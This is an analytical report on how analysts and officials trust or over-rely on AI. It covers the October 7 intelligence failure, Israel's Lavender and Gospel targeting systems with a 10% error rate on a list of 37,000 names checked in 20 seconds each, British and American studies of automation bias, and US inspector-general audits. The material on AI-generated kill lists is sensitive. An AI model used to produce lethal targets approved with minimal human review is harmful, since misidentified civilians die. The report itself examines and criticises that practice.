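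The case for blaming technology rests on these findings and on Sariel's admission that "we believed the land barrier and intelligence units alone would secure us". Commentators have gone further. A military correspondent quoted by DW wrote that Israel's leaders had become "addicted" to intelligence from sophisticated technology. Milshtein (2026) argues in *50 years and one day* that confidence in technology replaced an understanding of Hamas's culture. If the army neglected its linguists and regional experts because it trusted technology, and better ones would have taken the plan seriously, then technology helped to cause the mistaken belief as well as the thin defence.

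The argument against blaming automation is that the machines and interception units had provided much of the information the army needed. An officer who believed that Hamas was deterred could explain away the plan, the rehearsals and the SIM cards, whether the information came from a program or a spy. The same evidence could have been enough for an officer who believed V. to send tanks to the border. The human red teams also wrongly concluded that Hamas was deterred.

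On the public evidence, the second case better explains why no warning came, and the first better explains why so few soldiers were in place at the time. Neither is automation bias in the strict sense, because the published findings do not trace the surprise to analysts accepting a program's wrong answer. The army's neglect of V. is closer to the opposite problem, since the army had a correct human judgment and didn't use it.

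That conclusion could change, because much of the evidence is still secret or missing. Bob reports in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* that the Turgeman panel found the army needed to redo five of its inquiries. The army has published only a small part of the panel's findings, and the panel delivered its conclusions about responsibility orally, as Ynet's *Between accountability and absurdity* notes. Numa was still investigating in July, and his mandate excludes political leaders. By the third anniversary, Israel had not appointed a state commission of inquiry. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, critics told Helm (2026) that this delay made lost evidence and confused testimony more likely.

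Some of the human problems may also persist, and better cameras won't help if the people watching them don't report what they see. In August 2026 the October Council, which represents survivors and bereaved families, cited soldiers and border-camera lookouts who said personnel were still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*).

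### What Lavender and the Gospel are said to do

In a 2021 book, a "Brigadier General Y.S." argued for combining human and artificial intelligence, including to produce targets quickly in wartime. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, identified Y.S. as the commander of Unit 8200, the post that Sariel then held. The investigation focused on a system of this kind that the army was using in Gaza.

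Six intelligence officers who had worked with automated analysis systems during the war, all speaking anonymously, described Lavender as a program that looks for people. According to Fortune (2024), it learned from information about known militants, then scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Four of the officers said Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men early in the war, according to a Guardian report republished by Ednews.

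The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects as targets. Former officers had earlier told +972 that it generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. Abraham told Democracy Now! that another system, reportedly called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on Lavender's list and helped the army strike them at home at night, when their families were there too.

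The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. One told Abraham that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The army did not require officers to find out why the system had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. They knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none, according to the excerpt in Longreads (2024).

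### What a 10% error rate means for a list of 37,000

At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 names would wrongly include 3,700 people, though a tool that is right nine times in ten may seem reliable to someone looking at one name. An officer who approved 60 names a day without really checking them would approve about six wrong ones. These figures count listings rather than deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. They also leave out relatives and neighbours, who could die in a strike on a correctly identified militant.

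Abraham reports that officers checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected and found about 90% of them correct. The 10% error rate is at least a relevant measure, because the check tested precision, the share of flags that are correct.

The error rate is a rough estimate. If the sample had 300 names and 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The result also depends on what the officers counted as correct. If any affiliation with Hamas was enough, a clerk could count as a correct identification. The officers may also have checked names against the same intelligence that the program used, in which case they could have repeated its mistakes.

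An average error rate can hide large differences within a list. Suppose 5% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were wrongly listed, and 16% of the next 17,000. The overall rate would be about 10%, but nearly three-quarters of the mistakes would be in the lower-scoring group. If the army lowered the score needed to get on the list, a test at the old threshold would understate the error rate.

The number of mistakes that remain after checking is

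mistakes left = *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *n* is the number of names, *e* the error rate and *c* the share of wrong names that the check catches. A check that caught 80% of them would leave 740. Looking only at whether the target is a man catches the women whom the program listed by mistake. It misses a male civilian who shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone, so *c* may be close to zero.

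Better checks take longer. The table shows how long a hypothetical team of 20 analysts would need to check the whole list, working eight hours a day on nothing else.

| Time per name | Total hours | Working days for 20 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1.3 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 39 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 231 |

An army that wants thousands of targets within weeks therefore has a strong incentive to keep checks short. But the officer who described himself as a stamp of approval said he handled "dozens" of names a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 names take 20 minutes, so he could have spent longer on each one unless other duties filled the rest of his shift.

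### The army's account

The IDF rejected the story at once, saying in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict who was one, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It published a fuller explanation that June (IDF, 2024) and last updated it on 19 October 2026. In that explanation, the IDF still calls the claim that the two systems select targets autonomously "completely false".

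| | Officers who spoke to Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| **What Lavender is** | A program that rates how likely people are to be militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence; not a list of people eligible for attack |
| **The analyst's check** | Often about 20 seconds | A human must identify every target; a listing in Lavender is not enough |
| **Approval** | General permission to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war | An intelligence officer approves the target, then a commander decides on the strike |
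| **Error rate** | About 10% | None given |

The army says that an analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion from the Gospel. It also says that commanders must assess the expected harm to civilians separately for every strike.

Some of the disagreement is about words. The officers said that people approved Lavender's recommendations with hardly a look, not that it launched attacks by itself, so denying that the system is autonomous does not answer them. The distinction between a database of operatives and a target list also makes little difference in practice, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, as a report on Space War pointed out.

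The army and the officers do disagree about whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and whether commanders allowed officers to skip an independent examination in the first weeks of the war. Since the army describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did, both accounts could be accurate if officers departed from the written rules, but not if the army is right that every target received a thorough examination. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible, and argues that both systems could be a useful starting point if enough analysts investigated each recommendation.

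Neither account is easy to verify. The officers are anonymous and all spoke to the same journalist, but there are six of them, and several admitted to conduct that reflects badly on themselves. The army has access to all the records, but it has an interest in denying that it broke its own rules, and it has not published logs showing how long analysts spent on each name.

### Over-trust or a decision to accept errors

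If the officers' account is accurate, they relied on Lavender far too much, though it is less clear whether they also trusted it too much. One said that he had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. This is good evidence that at least one officer trusted the program, and that his trust reduced his sense of responsibility.

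But the officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong. Abraham's sources describe general permission from above and a very permissive bombing policy, which suggests that officers approved the lists mainly because they, or the people giving them orders, had decided the mistakes were acceptable, and not because they thought the machine was always right. Lavender still mattered, because the army could hardly have produced so many names so quickly without it. That speed multiplied any errors already there, as it did with the database entry for the school in Minab.

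Officers also demanded more or less evidence depending on what their commanders wanted. Before the attack, the army did not move even a few tanks, despite a detailed plan, rehearsals and a sergeant's warning. Weeks later, by the officers' account, a program's score and a 20-second check were enough for it to bomb a house. More training about the limits of AI would probably have changed little, because the officers already knew the error rate. A rule requiring a minimum check of each name, with records inspected by someone outside the unit, would have been more likely to help.

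## British studies and laboratory tests of analysts' trust in AI

The officers who used Lavender in a war later described their trust in it to a journalist. British researchers have asked intelligence staff similar questions in calmer conditions. Much of this work comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Other researchers, several of them American, have run experiments to see what people do when some of a machine's advice is wrong, but very few of their participants were serving analysts.

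### The 2022 study of analysts

In December 2022 CETaS published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a study of what analysts need before they can trust machine learning. Anna Knack led the research team, which consulted national security stakeholders. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers thought the software could be most useful for sifting and prioritising large volumes of data, but much depended on the analyst's expertise and the setting. They also found that technical explanations of machine learning tended to focus on the mathematics.

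Knack said the difficulty was giving users the right amount of technical information to maintain "the appropriate level of trust". The team recommended tailoring explanations to the reader, because data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different ones. It also recommended that developers involve analysts in testing the models and the screens that display their output, and design the software from the start to fit analysts' existing tools. The team also wanted a standard vocabulary for machine learning, and data scientists available to support analysts.

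This advice is sensible, but it comes from consultation. An analyst who says that a clearer explanation would make a tool easier to trust is probably right. However, only a test with known errors can show whether the explanation would also help the analyst catch more of the tool's mistakes.

### The 2024 study of officials

CETaS next looked at the readers of intelligence assessments. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials about "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that come wholly or partly from machine learning. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the British government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study.

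Between June 2023 and January 2024 the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and assessment staff. They also ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from across government. The officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using assessments that drew on the output of an invented but technically plausible classification program.

The officials questioned the AI-enriched intelligence much harder than they normally would other sources. All of them were uneasy about models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they asked for open or secret reporting to back up the results. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would have let the program's output trigger an investigation, but not high-stakes action on its own.

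The officials' knowledge of the technology also made a difference. A minority asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the models and how the system had performed in the past. Those with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant who admitted to knowing very little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

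The officials' caution looks like the opposite of a 20-second check on a name from Lavender, but the exercise can't show whether it was justified. The program's output was fictitious, so there was no correct answer to score their decisions against. If the program had been reliable, their caution would have been algorithm aversion. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behaviour, and it could have encouraged them to ask careful questions.

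Hughes and colleagues saw drawbacks to being cautious about AI. They argued that refusing to use a helpful AI tool could breach the British analytic standard requiring comprehensive coverage of the available information, because analysts would miss patterns in data they had no time to read. But checking every output by hand could use up all the time the tool had saved.

### Reducing a model's performance to one rating

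The researchers proposed giving less technical detail as a finding moves towards the minister. An analyst would start with measures such as a model's error rates and the origin of its training data. The analyst would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would inform the choice of probability words, for which Britain has its own standard scale.

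A single rating is easy to read, but like an image detector's accuracy score, it can hide whether a program tends to raise false alarms or miss real cases. A minister who wants to accuse a foreign government of running a particular social media account needs a program that rarely raises false alarms, while an investigator who must find all of that government's accounts needs one that rarely misses any.

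Hughes and colleagues recommended making extra technical information available on request, for instance in an annex. They also recommended guidance on wording AI-related caveats, a review of analysts' training needs, and short optional briefings by experts before high-stakes meetings. They called for a formal accreditation programme because the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems. Individual agencies would still have to test whether a system suited a particular problem.

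The researchers recommended offering decision-makers training "to build their trust" in assessments that use AI. Basic lessons about AI and its testing could help officials tell a good system from a bad one, but the stated aim is odd, because a course that made them trust a poor classifier would also meet it. The researchers also expected that expert briefings might become unnecessary once officials grew more comfortable with AI, but people can grow comfortable with a tool through habit, whether or not it is reliable.

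### Assurance and training since 2024

The UK government's announcement of the 2024 findings, *AI will be key to future national security decision-making*, presented AI as a valuable tool for senior decision-makers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the government has carried out the recommendations, since even the published study could not cover how much AI the assessment staff were using.

CETaS returned to the testing problem in January 2026 with *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026). The paper reported that a range of factors were limiting both the supply of AI assurance services, which check that a system performs as it should, and the demand for them. An agency that follows the 2024 advice and leaves part of the testing to its own staff or contractors therefore can't assume that enough qualified testers are available.

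The case for training has also become more specific. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, an essay from June 2026, argues that analysts don't need to learn how to build AI tools but must be able to answer three sets of questions about them. What kind of question can the tool answer, and is it the one the decision-maker asked? Was the data used to develop the tool similar enough to the data in the current case? What does the output represent, for example a description, a prediction or a cause?

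The essay also distinguishes work that analysts could do themselves from results they could not have reached alone. An analyst can check a machine's count of vehicles by counting some of them. If a program finds a pattern across millions of phone records, no analyst can repeat the search by hand, so analysts have to focus on checking the data and the method. The essay gives reasons for teaching this distinction but doesn't test whether analysts who learn it make better judgments.

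### Real incidents in which users gained or lost trust

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) used the critical incident technique, which asks people about particular events. This usually gives more reliable answers than asking for their general opinions. They collected incidents in which people doing intelligence work had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The most prominent factors were how well the AI performed and whether people could understand its output.

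Incidents like these are more realistic than an invented election threat, but they probably leave out much automation bias, because a person can only describe losing trust in a program after noticing that something went wrong. If an analyst accepts a false translation and nobody finds out, the analyst has no incident to report.

The same research found several cases in which a user's trust depended on how other people used the AI. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) distinguishes this effect from that of a colleague's recommendation or the system's reputation. For instance, a new analyst might stop checking a program's output after seeing an experienced colleague stop, even though the colleague never said the program was reliable. An office could come to rely on a tool this way without anybody having tested it.

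### Why experiments with analysts are rare

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), explains why the laboratory struggled to measure AI's effect on analysts. Its researchers can record measures such as speed, correct answers, heart rate and how demanding people find a task. But few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests, and permission takes a long time to get, so there may be too few results to separate a real effect from chance.

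Dstl uses an old distinction between puzzles, which have an answer that someone can check, and mysteries, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. Experiments need puzzles because researchers have to know when a participant is wrong, but senior officials more often want help with mysteries. Dstl's researchers sometimes had to settle for rougher and faster evaluations. They also learned from talking to users, some of whom felt they were babysitting "a narrow-minded genius".

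### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in a national security task avoided the shortage of analysts by recruiting members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary.

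After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

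Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a question with two possible answers contradicts a person about half the time, so participants switched in less than half of the disagreements. They switched more on hard rounds and less if they had done well in practice. They also followed a source somewhat more when it was described as well tested rather than still in testing, but for the AI this raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points.

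Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They asked participants about their familiarity with AI, experience of using it or writing programs, and factual knowledge. The table shows the estimated chance that a person would switch after advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
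|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity** | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| **Experience** | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **Knowledge** | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| **All three combined** | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fits the prediction, although the right-hand column is less certain than the rest because few people had very high scores. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Still, a little familiarity with AI went with more reliance on it, which might matter to an agency that gives its staff a one-hour introduction.

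These figures measure how often people followed the advice, not how often they were wrong to do so. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice answers right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by listening to an adviser, especially one that has been extensively tested. Unlike the researchers, the participants did not know that the advice was no better than chance.

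### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

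| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of survey** | 2025 | 2022 |
| **Men** | 72% | 43% |
| **Practice answers correct** | 77% | 52% |
| **Background in AI (0 to 1)** | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| **Trust in AI (0 to 1)** | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| **Switched after advice** | 14% | 23% |

The two groups had almost the same score on the trust questionnaire but relied on the advice to very different degrees. Their answers to individual questions also differed. Cadets were more likely than members of the public to find AI exciting, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. Among the public, those who thought AI was more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

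Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone than members of the public to misusing the AI's advice, and that their trust in it was better calibrated. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture, members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but say they can't prove it.

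Another explanation is that the cadets were simply better at identifying aircraft. Suppose a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the chance that the adviser is right is

*b*(1 − *a*) / (*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose everyone assumes that the adviser is right 70% of the time. When they disagree with the adviser, a member of the public who is right 52% of the time should put the chance that the adviser is right at 68%, and switch. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should put that chance at 41%, and keep the first answer. Cadets could therefore switch less often than the public even if both groups trust the adviser equally. Kahn and colleagues allow for individual differences in their statistical tests, but the switching rates in the table are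 not adjusted for them.

The groups also differ in ways unrelated to military training. The participants from the public came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The researchers argue that this matters little because the aircraft task does not require knowledge of technology. That seems fair for identifying the aircraft, but three more years of experience with AI could well affect how people treat its advice.

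Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when testing was described as still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference to them. The public hardly responded to what they were told about testing. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. But it could not help the cadets in this experiment, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. An analyst who sees that a model is accredited, without knowing what the accreditors tested, could make the same mistake.

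### A tool for mapping arguments

*Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) reports an evaluation of CISpaces, a research prototype for working through conflicting evidence. Professional analysts took part in the evaluation, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the prototype. CISpaces uses argumentation theory to map the claims that support or undermine a conclusion, and it records where each piece of information came from. In principle, this would let analysts see how much of a judgment depended on one source, such as Curveball.

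Toniolo and colleagues developed their research on CISpaces with support from analysts at British, American and international agencies. In the evaluation, analysts compared CISpaces with the software they already used, and their answers suggested that they intended to adopt it. The researchers, who had also designed the tool, concluded that its methods improve performance in intelligence analysis. An intention to adopt the tool is evidence that analysts accept it, but a record of them using it and reaching better answers would be stronger evidence of improved performance.

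The main drawback they found was that CISpaces did not meet the format standards for inputs and outputs at the analysts' organisations. Analysts can trust a tool and still not use it because someone would have to retype its output into an official template.

### Ten analysts and an automatic report writer

SmartBook is closer to the language models that agencies now use. It groups news articles into events, generates questions a strategist might ask about each event, and writes short answers with links to the sources. Before completing the design, Reddy, Lee and colleagues (*SMARTBOOK*, 2023) interviewed ten intelligence analysts with government and military experience, then had them work through the steps of writing a situation report.

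Nine of the ten analysts stressed that AI should extend their own abilities. Eight judged AI much as they would a human colleague, by whether it gave dependable information and showed its reasoning. The analysts did not hold AI to a higher standard. Four wanted considerable control over matters such as the choice of sources, while the other six preferred to review the finished work as they would a junior colleague's.

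The officials in the CETaS exercise did hold AI to a higher standard. They had to make a high-stakes decision about the output of a model they could not examine, whereas SmartBook's analysts were discussing a draft with links they could follow. But the comparison with a junior colleague is weak because a supervisor learns over time what a particular person tends to get wrong. People also often write hesitantly when they don't know something, while a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

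The researchers also had an expert analyst edit SmartBook's summaries until they were acceptable. The analyst removed less than 2.5% of the text, corrected a few factual errors, and spent most of the effort adding evidence. In a separate review, reviewers found tactically useful information in more than 90% of the summaries and consistently preferred SmartBook's summaries to those of a language model with web search.

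This is encouraging for a first draft, but the share of text removed is a poor measure of accuracy. In a 200-word summary, 2.5% is five words, and a single missing "not" can reverse the meaning. A low figure could also mean that the editor overlooked mistakes in plausible prose. The researchers could have tested for this by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the editor found.

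SmartBook used models from 2023, and tests of that generation are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave models including GPT-4 three exercises that trainee analysts use. Each exercise required the models to find a hidden plot in 41 to 111 short reports, many of them irrelevant. The models mostly summarised the reports and failed to make the deeper connections, even with software that helped them keep track of the evidence. An analyst who had learned to trust or distrust language models from experience like this would need to learn again with each new version.

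### When explanations help

Analysts ask for explanations in almost all of these studies. *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, starts from the idea that people and machines need enough common ground to communicate. Knowing which numerical features raised a program's score may be useful to an engineer but may not help an analyst understand the result.

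An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In their review, Kahn and colleagues write that the best designs encourage people to question an output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Both CETaS and Dorton and Harper recorded what people said about explanations, so their work can't show whether an explanation helped anyone catch an error.

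It therefore seems best to judge an explanation by what it lets the analyst check. If a program reports that troops are moving towards a border, a statement that the model is highly confident gives the analyst nothing to look up. With a link to the original report and the relevant sentence highlighted, an analyst who has time to open it can see within a minute whether the troops were moving or only had orders to move. Hughes and colleagues similarly say that language models need to cite sources accurately so that analysts can verify what they write.

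### Experience and the loss of skill

People can learn from experience where a tool fails, but they have few chances to learn this if it seldom fails. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with machines that were consistently very accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate program can leave fewer errors even if its users show more automation bias, so the bias alone isn't a reason for agencies to prefer worse tools. Suppose a program gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and its trusting users catch only one of the mistakes, leaving nine. If a weaker program makes 100 mistakes and its suspicious users catch half of them, 50 remain. The nine mistakes matter most if an adversary can cause them deliberately, or if they tend to occur in the unusual cases for which the agency needs its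 analysts.

In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of the Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) warned that AI could erode analysts' skills in combining intelligence from different sources to find and track targets. They recommended a plan to prevent this, which could include data sets for analysts to practise recognising useful information. They also wanted analysts to study the limits of a system's training data so that they could anticipate its mistakes.

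Skill loss would also weaken the human check on the machine. In the aircraft example, a person who is right 77% of the time has good reason to overrule an adviser who is right 70% of the time. If that person's accuracy fell to 52% through lack of practice, it would make more sense to defer to the adviser, and the human check would add little. Hughes and colleagues note that an analyst needs more expertise in the subject than the model has to catch an irrelevant or naive answer. The Israeli units that expected a speech-to-text program to replace Arabic speakers would have had fewer people able to notice what its transcripts missed.

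The RAND warning is a forecast of risk, and the experiments are too short to test it. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. To measure skill loss, an agency would have to follow analysts for months or years and occasionally have them solve a problem without the software. It could use RAND's practice data for these tests and compare the results with those of colleagues who had never used the tool.

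Warren and colleagues also advised the Air Force to address "tool fatigue" by choosing fewer AI tools and favouring those that fit existing workflows and need less training support. Each tool has its own pattern of mistakes, and an analyst with a dozen tools has less time to learn any one well.

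## Inspector general audits of AI in US intelligence agencies

Researchers who study analysts' trust in AI usually depend on volunteers and invented problems. An inspector general can examine an agency's records and question its staff, so audits could be a better source on how analysts use real tools. In December 2022 Congress ordered an audit of AI in each US intelligence agency. The audits made public mostly cover the agencies' progress in adopting AI and what was slowing them down.

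### What Congress ordered

The order is in section 6721 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises a related duty, under which each agency had to report to Congress on its efforts to develop, acquire and use AI for intelligence. Those reports were due by 21 June 2023. The inspectors general had until December 2024 to complete their audits, which had three tasks:

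1. Evaluate the agency's efforts to use AI to improve intelligence collection and analysis, and whether they follow guidance from the director of national intelligence.
2. Determine how far the agency has carried out each provision in the act's part on emerging technologies.
3. Identify any administrative or technical barriers to "accelerated adoption" of AI.

Congress appears to have worried that the agencies were using too little AI. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Fact Sheet on FY23 Intelligence Authorization Act* lists successful adoption of emerging technologies among the law's main themes. Failing to adopt a good program is under-reliance on a large scale, because the agency gets no benefit from any of the program's correct answers. The three tasks deal much less directly with over-reliance.

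The first task gave auditors a reason to ask about errors, because it covers any guidance on evaluating AI systems and their "accurate, secure, ethical, and reliable" use. But in 2024 the auditors' main standard was a pair of ethics documents that ODNI had published in July 2020. The documents' six principles include respecting the law, maintaining objectivity and being informed by science. These principles are too general for an auditor to use in deciding how many mistakes are too many. ODNI was still drafting its AI directive, ICD 505, when most of the auditors did their work.

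### The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration

The Justice Department has two members of the intelligence community, the FBI and a small intelligence office in the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The department's Office of the Inspector General reported in *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that both were in the early stages of using AI.

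The FBI's main safeguard is an AI Ethics Council, which it created in November 2021. A team that wants to take an AI project beyond research describes the project's purpose, risks, effect on privacy and plans for monitoring. The council discusses the project with the team and then votes. If the team can't show that the project meets the ethical requirements, it has to revise its plan or drop the project.

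Between January 2022 and July 2024 the council approved 20 projects, taking an average of 40 days for each. In 2024 the FBI paused all but urgent reviews because new government-wide rules on AI were coming out. By July, 17 projects had been waiting for an average of 173 days, and one for 302 days. The auditors discussed this queue as a barrier to adoption.

The FBI originally exempted AI on national security systems, which include the computers used for intelligence work, from the council's review. It decided to end the exemption only in anticipation of an October 2024 White House memorandum. The 20 approvals may therefore provide little information about the programs that intelligence analysts were using. The auditors did not review the council's process comprehensively, so they could not establish how closely the council examined accuracy.

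FBI staff said that vendors sometimes build AI into ordinary products without disclosing it. The FBI can be certain whether a product contains AI only if it receives a list of the software's components, which is still uncommon. Employees could therefore use AI without knowing it, and analysts who don't know can't adjust how much they trust it. One official was also concerned that vendors don't have to get independent tests of their models' accuracy. The FBI works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test the accuracy of certain facial recognition programs, but the auditors don't give the results.

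The DEA's intelligence office had one AI tool, which sorts and summarises foreign open-source reporting on drugs for the agency's leaders. Another intelligence agency had developed and vetted it. The auditors do not report what the vetting involved, or whether anyone at the DEA had compared the summaries with the originals. As with Curveball's reports, each agency could assume the other had done the checking. Even a careful test on one task may not show how well a tool will do on another. For example, a program that summarises news about missiles well might misread local slang for fentanyl.

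The auditors thought the DEA office should explore AI more actively. Its staff review thousands of investigative reports a month and produce about 800 intelligence products without automation. They had no backlog, but the auditors thought automation would probably make them more efficient. The office had already tried to obtain tools for this work but failed because the DEA preferred to spend its money on tools for the entire agency.

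The audit made five recommendations. It called on both agencies to identify their AI needs and send Congress the reports due in June 2023, which neither had done by September 2024. It also called on the FBI to delegate a special authority to buy research and prototypes outside the usual contracting rules. The agencies agreed to all five recommendations.

### Energy and Treasury

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) reports that the department's intelligence office was using AI from other agencies and planned to introduce some of its own. The office had formed a data science working group in 2019 and appointed a chief AI officer in February 2024.

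Officials told the auditors that they lacked money, skilled people and modern computer systems. They had completed the 2025 budget without enough money for AI and could not expect enough until the 2026 budget. The office's plan for its computer network did not include AI. Its chief information officer had no experience introducing AI and intended to manage it with the controls used for ordinary software, such as configuration management. Those controls track which version of a program is installed and who changed it, but they would not detect that an unchanged program was making more mistakes because the subject matter had changed.

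The auditors recommended sending Congress the overdue report, continuing to press for funding, and training the responsible officials in AI. Managers agreed, and promised to send the report by the end of February 2025 and to train the entire office regularly.

The audit excluded AI that the department's national laboratories develop for other intelligence agencies with those agencies' funding. The receiving agency's auditor might examine such a program or regard it as the laboratory's work. When each inspector general examines a single department, a program that passes between two departments can be missed by both audits. The summariser the DEA borrowed presents the same problem.

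*OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025), a report by the Treasury Office of Inspector General, found that Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA) had no AI. OIA had asked for money to explore AI in its 2025 budget, but Treasury left the item out of the department's request. Officials also cited a lack of guidance, trained staff and computing capacity as barriers. They thought special purchasing authority was no longer an obstacle, because the director of national intelligence had granted it in February 2024. The auditors disagreed because Treasury had not yet written rules for using it.

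The audit's two findings are about missed deadlines. Treasury's report reached Congress 33 days late because the acting chief information officer thought he only had to write part of it. He learned on the due date that he was responsible for the whole report. The office was also 402 days late in naming an official to oversee certain security approvals for computer systems. The auditors recommended a written procedure for assigning such duties, and managers agreed to introduce one.

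| | FBI | DEA office | Energy | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in use in 2024** | Inventory unfinished | One borrowed tool | Borrowed tools | None |
| **Legal provisions counted** | 15 | 15 | 13 | 23 |
| **Provisions fulfilled** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Recommendations** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The number of provisions an agency fulfilled is a poor measure of its performance, because auditors at different agencies counted different provisions and most of those provisions depended on ODNI. Ten of the 15 on the Justice list and 11 of the 13 on Energy's had to wait for ODNI to act. Of the 23 that Treasury's auditors counted, the director of national intelligence had to carry out 16 in consultation or coordination with the agencies. Treasury's intelligence office had primary responsibility for the other seven, but three of those had to wait for the director to issue guidelines.

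### The audit of ODNI

ODNI's own auditors, in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, completed their audit in December 2024 and summarized it briefly in the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). They found that parts of ODNI were developing or using AI, that some barriers slowed its adoption, and that ODNI was coordinating with the other agencies "through various means". They made no recommendations because ODNI was continuing to make progress on the law's provisions.

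This result is surprisingly mild, because in August 2024 officials from the same inspector general's office had confirmed to the Justice auditors that ODNI had not acted on several provisions. Treasury's auditors also found that the director had not issued the AI policies the law required, although ODNI had consulted the agencies about them.

Timing may explain some of the difference. After finishing their fieldwork, the Energy auditors heard that ODNI had recently circulated a draft AI policy and asked agencies for information on several other provisions. ODNI's auditors may have credited the office with work that the other agencies had not yet seen. The details are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether "progress" meant finished policies or drafts.

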